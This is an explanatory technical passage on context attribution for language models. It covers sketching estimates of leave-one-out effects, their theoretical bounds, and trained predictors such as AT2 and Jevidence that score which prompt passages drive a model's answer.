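Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of evaluation calls needed to estimate every leave-one-out value can depend on the permitted error and not on the length of the prompt. Their method requires a way to remove a token gradually. Each token j gets a number w_j between 0 (present) and 1 (removed), and every attention head computes

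output = Σ_j (1 − w_j)·exp(a_j)·u_j / Σ_j (1 − w_j)·exp(a_j)

where a_j is the token's attention score and u_j its value vector. Setting w_j to 1 has the same effect as deleting the token and leaving the others in their original positions. The target score becomes a function φ(w), and the leave-one-out value for token i is φ(e_i), where e_i has a 1 for token i and zeros elsewhere.

The gradient at w = 0 predicts each removal with a straight line, which can be far off. Consider a prompt with two tokens and

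φ(w) = 10 − 3·w1 − w2 − 4·w1² + 2·w1·w2

The gradient is (−3, −1), so it predicts scores of 7 and 9 after the removals. The true values are 3 and 9. The missing −4 comes from the squared term for w1. We can arrange the second-degree terms in a table:

A = [−4, 1; 1, 0]

Leave-one-out needs only the diagonal entries, −4 and 0. The other entries describe interactions between tokens. For 4,096 tokens, this table has about 17 million entries and the table of third-degree terms has about 69 billion, so computing every entry is impractical.

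A sketch estimates the diagonal without computing the table. It uses a list g that holds a random sign, +1 or −1, for each token. Multiplying the table by g gives (−4·g1 + g2, g1), and multiplying each entry by its token's sign gives (−4 + g1·g2, g1·g2). The product g1·g2 is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so one draw gives either (−3, 1) or (−5, −1), and the average is (−4, 0), the correct diagonal. The error in each draw comes entirely from the interaction between the tokens.

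The product of A and g is half the rate at which the gradient changes as w moves in direction g. Liaw and colleagues compute it by applying forward-mode differentiation to the backward pass, which gives the change along g in the gradient for every token. An earlier kind of sketch differentiates only the forward pass and gets a single number per degree that mixes all the tokens. To include higher-degree terms, the new method carries the coefficients of a polynomial through the calculation instead of single numbers. It also uses random complex numbers, because real ones don't give correct averages at higher degrees.

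The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute sketches for m random directions.
2. For each token and degree, discard the most extreme estimates and average the rest.
3. Use the same sketches to estimate which K tokens have the least reliable scores, and test those tokens by removing them.
4. For every other token, add the original score, the gradient and the estimated higher-degree terms.

### The stability assumption and the bound

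The guarantee requires the higher-degree terms to shrink quickly. If T_r is the table of terms of degree r and ‖T_r‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, a function is stable if

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r

for every B > 0 and every degree r ≥ 1, where α(B) sets the scale. The proof uses B = 4, so α(4) must be finite and the limit on the terms falls fourfold with each degree. The algorithm can then ignore terms beyond degree N = log₄(1/ε), where ε sets the permitted error. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are within ε·α(4) of the true values, and the number of calls is at most proportional to

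min{ n, (√log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε }

where n is the number of tokens.

The number of calls does not depend on the prompt's length because stability limits the tokens' combined interactions. If the variances of the tokens' estimates sum to at most 1, no more than 1/ε tokens can have a variance above ε. The algorithm tests those tokens directly. Averaging about 1/ε sketches then reduces the variance of the others from at most ε to about ε², so their error is about ε. Halving the error therefore takes slightly more than twice as many calls, whereas ordinary sampling needs four times as many.

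The guarantee is limited in practice. With the constants in the proof, ε = 1/16 and δ = 0.01 require about 19,500 calls, so the method is proven to save calls only on prompts longer than about 19,500 tokens. The permitted error also depends on α(4). In the two-token example, α(4) is about 68, so ε = 1/16 guarantees an error of at most 4.2, which is more than half the effect of removing the first token. If longer prompts contain more interactions, α(4) can increase with prompt length, and more calls are then needed to keep the same absolute error.

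### What an evaluation call is

An evaluation call does more than a forward pass. In the formal definition, the caller chooses the weights w, a direction g and a degree N. The call returns the target score, that score's gradient for every token, and the derivatives of that gradient along g up to degree N. This counts as one call whatever N is, although computation grows slightly faster than N and memory grows in proportion to N.

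The method therefore requires enough access to the model to change its attention calculation and run a backward pass through it. An interface that returns only text or log-probabilities does not allow this. The method also combines the forward and backward approaches, because it uses backward passes to estimate what a forward method measures.

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to such calls can do substantially better on every stable function. Even if it chooses each call in response to earlier results, it needs at least a constant times

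min{ n, √log(1/ε) / ε }

calls to succeed with probability 2/3. The proof uses functions with only second-degree terms and a random table A. Each call reveals at most two products of A with a chosen vector. After too few calls, much of the diagonal is still random, and at least one entry is likely to be far from any estimate. A forward pass returns less information than a call, so the limit also covers methods that only run the model forward. ContextCite can still manage with 32 runs on many prompts because it assumes that few sentences matter, while the proof uses functions in which many tokens have small effects.

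In a very small experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered a question about 12 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues tested that passage directly and sketched the other 11, with eight sketches in each of 128 trials. The estimates varied less than those from the earlier kind of sketch, and the terms shrank over the first four degrees. But they measured this decline with the answer-bearing passage kept in place, so it provides little evidence about stability when that passage is removed. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that removing all 12 passages one by one might have been faster.

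### Paying for the runs once, in training

A trained predictor can replace most of the runs for each new prompt. Dabkowski and Gal trained one for image classifiers in 2017. Their network is trained on the combined goals of the deletion and preservation games but outputs a mask in one pass. FastSHAP (2021) trains a network to output approximate Shapley values. Training compares the sum of the predicted scores with the classifier's output on random masks, so it doesn't require the exact values.

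For language models, AT2 uses the attention weights that the model has already computed. Averaging them over all heads is unreliable, so AT2 learns how much to trust each head:

score_i = Σ_h θ_h · (attention from the answer to passage i in head h)

where h runs over all the heads in all layers. To find the coefficients θ_h, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry took 2,000 training examples and ran the model with 32 random removals for each, which makes 64,000 forward passes. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the effects of the removals. After training, scoring an answer took less than half as long as a forward pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights. Compared with 32 runs for every answer, the training pays for itself after about 2,000 answers.

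AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model to many removals for each prompt, and more accurate than average attention or gradients. It also worked for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly.

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that choose from a list of answers without writing any text. It trains a linear predictor to reproduce leave-one-out scores from the attention at the last few positions of the prompt. The training set had 44,747 questions with about eight passages each, so computing the leave-one-out scores would take about 400,000 runs on short prompts. Once trained, Jevidence added 2% to 7% to the decision time of the models built from Gemma and was 33 to 36 times as fast as leave-one-out.

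Jevidence also matched human annotations of the relevant evidence better than leave-one-out did on 20 of 24 models, even though it learned from leave-one-out scores. One reason is that leave-one-out gives no credit to duplicate passages, while the model may still attend to both. But Cheng and colleagues were looking for evidence for the correct answer rather than for what changed the model's output. When the model answered wrongly, Jevidence could still find the passage that supported the right answer. That helps someone checking the answer, but it may not show which passage caused the error.

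### Prediction error instead of sampling error

AT2 and Jevidence draw no random masks when they explain a new prompt, so repeated runs give the same scores. The remaining error is the difference between the predicted and actual effects of removing part of the prompt. Repeated runs can't reduce or reveal this error.

Suppose a predictor has learned to give head A a coefficient of 2 and head B a coefficient of 0.1. On a new prompt, head A puts attention of 0.6 on the first passage and 0.1 on the second, while head B puts 0.2 on the first and 0.7 on the second. The predictor therefore scores the passages 1.22 and 0.27. If the model uses head B to copy the answer from the second passage on this kind of prompt, the ranking will be wrong every time, and training on more examples like the earlier ones won't correct it.

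The available tests on unfamiliar inputs are fairly encouraging. AT2 did about as well after training on general instructions as after training on the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for sentences. Jevidence, trained on documents with about eight passages, still did well on documents with about 37. But it was tested by comparing its rankings with human annotations, which doesn't measure how accurately it predicts the effects of removing passages.

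The user can check the predictions directly by removing random passages from the new prompt ten times and measuring the effect each time. If the measured and predicted effects disagree, the user can switch to ContextCite or leave-one-out for that prompt. The check takes ten more forward passes, about a third as many as ContextCite needs.
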